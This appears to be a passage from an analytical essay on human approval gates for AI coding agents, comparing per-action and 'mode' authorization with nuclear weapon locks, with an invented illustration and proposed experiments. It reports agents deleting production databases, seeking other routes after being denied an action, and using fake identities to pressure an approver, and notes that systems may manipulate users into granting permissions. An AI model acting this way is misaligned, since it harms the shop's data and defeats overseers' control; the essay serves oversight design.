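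The following illustration, with invented figures, adds a mode gate to the comparison. An agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them consequential, for 200 working days. Of the 1,000 consequential actions, 100 are mistakes that someone should stop. (In an Anthropic study summarized in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, about 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, or four in 500.)

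Suppose a person who answers 500 prompts a day catches 5% of the mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions. Also suppose that a person who answers only a few questions a day catches 40% of the mistakes visible in the questions, about the share of hidden defects that programmers fixed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Finally, assume that half the mistakes that will happen in a mode are visible in the request when the manager opens it, and that the system blocks every consequential action while the mode is closed.

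| Arrangement | Questions a day | Mistakes stopped | Mistakes that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action gate on all 500 actions | 500 | 5 | 95 |
| Action gate on the five consequential actions | 5 | 40 | 60 |
| Mode gate, with every mistake made while it is open | 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Mode gate, with half the mistakes made while it is closed | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| The same mode gate, plus action gates inside it | Up to 6 | 76 | 24 |

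Either version of the mode gate does better than 500 prompts. Whether it does better than five action gates depends on *c*, the share of mistakes made while the mode is closed. The mode gate stops *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.5 × 0.4 of the mistakes, which reaches 40% when *c* is 25%.

How carefully the manager checks matters less. If every mistake happened while the mode was open, the manager would have to catch more than 80% of the visible ones to do better than five action gates. The last row is probably optimistic, because someone who misses a mistake in the request may well miss it again in the action.

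So the answer depends on whether agents make their worst mistakes during work that people expect to be consequential or during work that they don't. Incidents of both kinds have been reported. PocketOS's agent deleted the production database while working in the testing environment, when a production mode would not have been authorized. The agent that reset 22 tables of a personal website was doing database work at the developer's request, so the mode would have been authorized.

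### Four objections to mode gates

An open mode permits every action it covers. If the manager opens production mode for a migration, the agent may also be able to delete the customer table. The shop can limit the mode to one database and one hour, keep its fixed limits in force, and require separate approval for the worst actions. These restrictions help, but a mode narrowed until it permits only one action is an action gate, and the manager would need to open a new one for each action.

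Harm can also build from steps that never trigger the gate. If an agent copies customer rows into a test file and later sends the file to a contractor, a gate on changes to the production database wouldn't apply to either step. The usual reply is to put gates where harm leaves the system, such as at payments, deletions and outgoing messages, and to have software track where the data came from. This works when the harm has an identifiable last step, but it wouldn't catch an agent that weakened a program's security through fifty small edits, each reasonable on its own.

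Waiting for authorization also slows work, which tempts people to grant it by default. Anthropic reports that users at companies that adopted auto mode propose about 25% more code changes, though faster teams may have been more likely to adopt it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

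Those experienced users still supervise the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of steps, compared with 5% for new users. But an interruption may come too late for an action that can't be undone. A mode that closes automatically is a better answer, because it ends even if everyone forgets about it. The shop would still have to answer requests quickly, or its engineers would ask for eight-hour modes every morning to avoid waiting.

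Finally, the approver may depend on the agent's own account of what it plans. Mitchell and colleagues' 2026 paper cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. With an action gate, trusted software can write the approval request from the action itself. This can't fully work for a mode gate, because most of the actions don't exist yet when the manager opens the mode.

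Trusted software can still list the powers the mode would grant. For example, it could display "This gives the agent permission to change or delete any table in the customer database until 15:00", which is true whatever the agent intends. The manager should probably base the decision mainly on that statement, and treat the agent's plan as a reason for the request that may turn out to be wrong. This makes the decision more reliable but harder, because the manager has to consider everything the agent could do.

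### Where the weapons comparison holds

The comparison with weapons works well for deciding where to keep the key. An agent with a production password in a file is in much the same position as Minuteman crews before 1977.

Authorizing a higher-consequence mode can also release actions that were already waiting. In the second Patriot shootdown, the order to ready the launchers released a shot at a target the computer had already selected. An agent could likewise build up a queue of blocked actions, and they could all run at once when the mode is opened. The shop could avoid this by discarding the queue and making the agent propose each action again.

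AI agents are in some ways easier to control than weapons. An agent's temporary password can expire in an hour, while a submarine may take weeks to get new codes. A shop that uses agents can also put more weight on preventing unauthorized actions than a missile force can, because wrongly blocking an authorized one usually only delays the shop's work.

### Where it breaks

A warhead has one dangerous function, so a lock on its arming circuit blocks every route to a nuclear explosion. But an agent can cause harm in many ways, and requiring authorization for its production mode might not stop it from leaking the shop's customer data through an email, a web request or a public code repository.

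Agents also look for other ways to take an action they have been denied. Brandwine describes an agent that is supposed to upgrade a database but becomes fixated on deleting and recreating it. When told that it lacks permission, it tries another way. Amazon got much better results by explaining that the action would disrupt production. This explanation, which a warhead would not need, is only another instruction that the agent may not follow.

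Unlike a weapon, an AI agent can also try to persuade the person whose authorization it needs. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that highly capable systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions. In the AISI incident, an agent used fake identities to press a person to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, according to TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*.

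Unlike a lock, an agent can be trained on the approvals it receives, which could unintentionally make this worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out that developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success. If tired users approve confident, simple plans, training on those approvals may produce more such plans.

The two gates also differ in how often they open. A real order to unlock a nuclear weapon would be the most serious moment of an officer's career, while the shop's manager might authorize production mode every week. Much of the case for mode gates depends on the decision being rare and serious, and it will be neither if the mode covers routine work.

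### What the sides disagree about

Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt supporters of mode gates, who expect people to make better decisions when asked fewer questions. People who had set rules in advance saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% for people who reviewed everything. Both groups felt equally in control.

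The 67% partly reflects who was asked, because people who chose "never" for a kind of action didn't see prompts about it. Each session also took only about 11 minutes, which is too short to cause much fatigue. The rules weren't mode gates, since nobody was deciding whether to grant a temporary power.

A better experiment would give everyone the same scripted work, as Yan's did, but last several weeks and make wrong actions rare. It would randomly assign people to approve higher-consequence modes, individual consequential actions or every action, then count the wrong actions they stopped and measure how much useful work the agent finished. It could also compare modes that close automatically with modes that users must close, to see how often people leave them open.

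A second question is when agents make consequential mistakes, since the illustration's result depended on that timing. Companies could study this without human approvers by withholding dangerous credentials by default, logging every attempt to use them, and recording whether the task called for them. If most of the mistaken attempts came during ordinary work, a mode gate would stop those attempts even if approvers reviewed requests poorly.

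Anthropic compared a classifier with testers who were answering prompts in the middle of other work. A fairer test of automated and human review would also compare the classifier with trained reviewers who see a handful of requests a day and have independent evidence about each. The test should include ordinary-looking commands aimed at the wrong target, since classifiers do badly on those, and should count the harmless actions that the classifier and the reviewers each block.

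Supporters of fixed limits have to show that agents remain useful under them. A company could give two groups of agents the same few months of work, one under fixed limits and one with modes that a person can open, and compare the tasks finished and the damage done. It should also count the exceptions that staff add to the limits. If they add one every week, the limits are working like modes that a person opens, but with a slower approval process.

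No experiment can settle the disagreement about responsibility. Someone could reasonably insist that a named person consent before an agent deletes customers' data, even if a classifier would catch more mistakes. Brandwine would answer that the person who deployed the agent is responsible anyway. According to The Next Web, IBM has said that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". But planted errors could show whether an approver had a realistic chance of catching a mistake, and it would be unfair to blame an approver who had no such chance.
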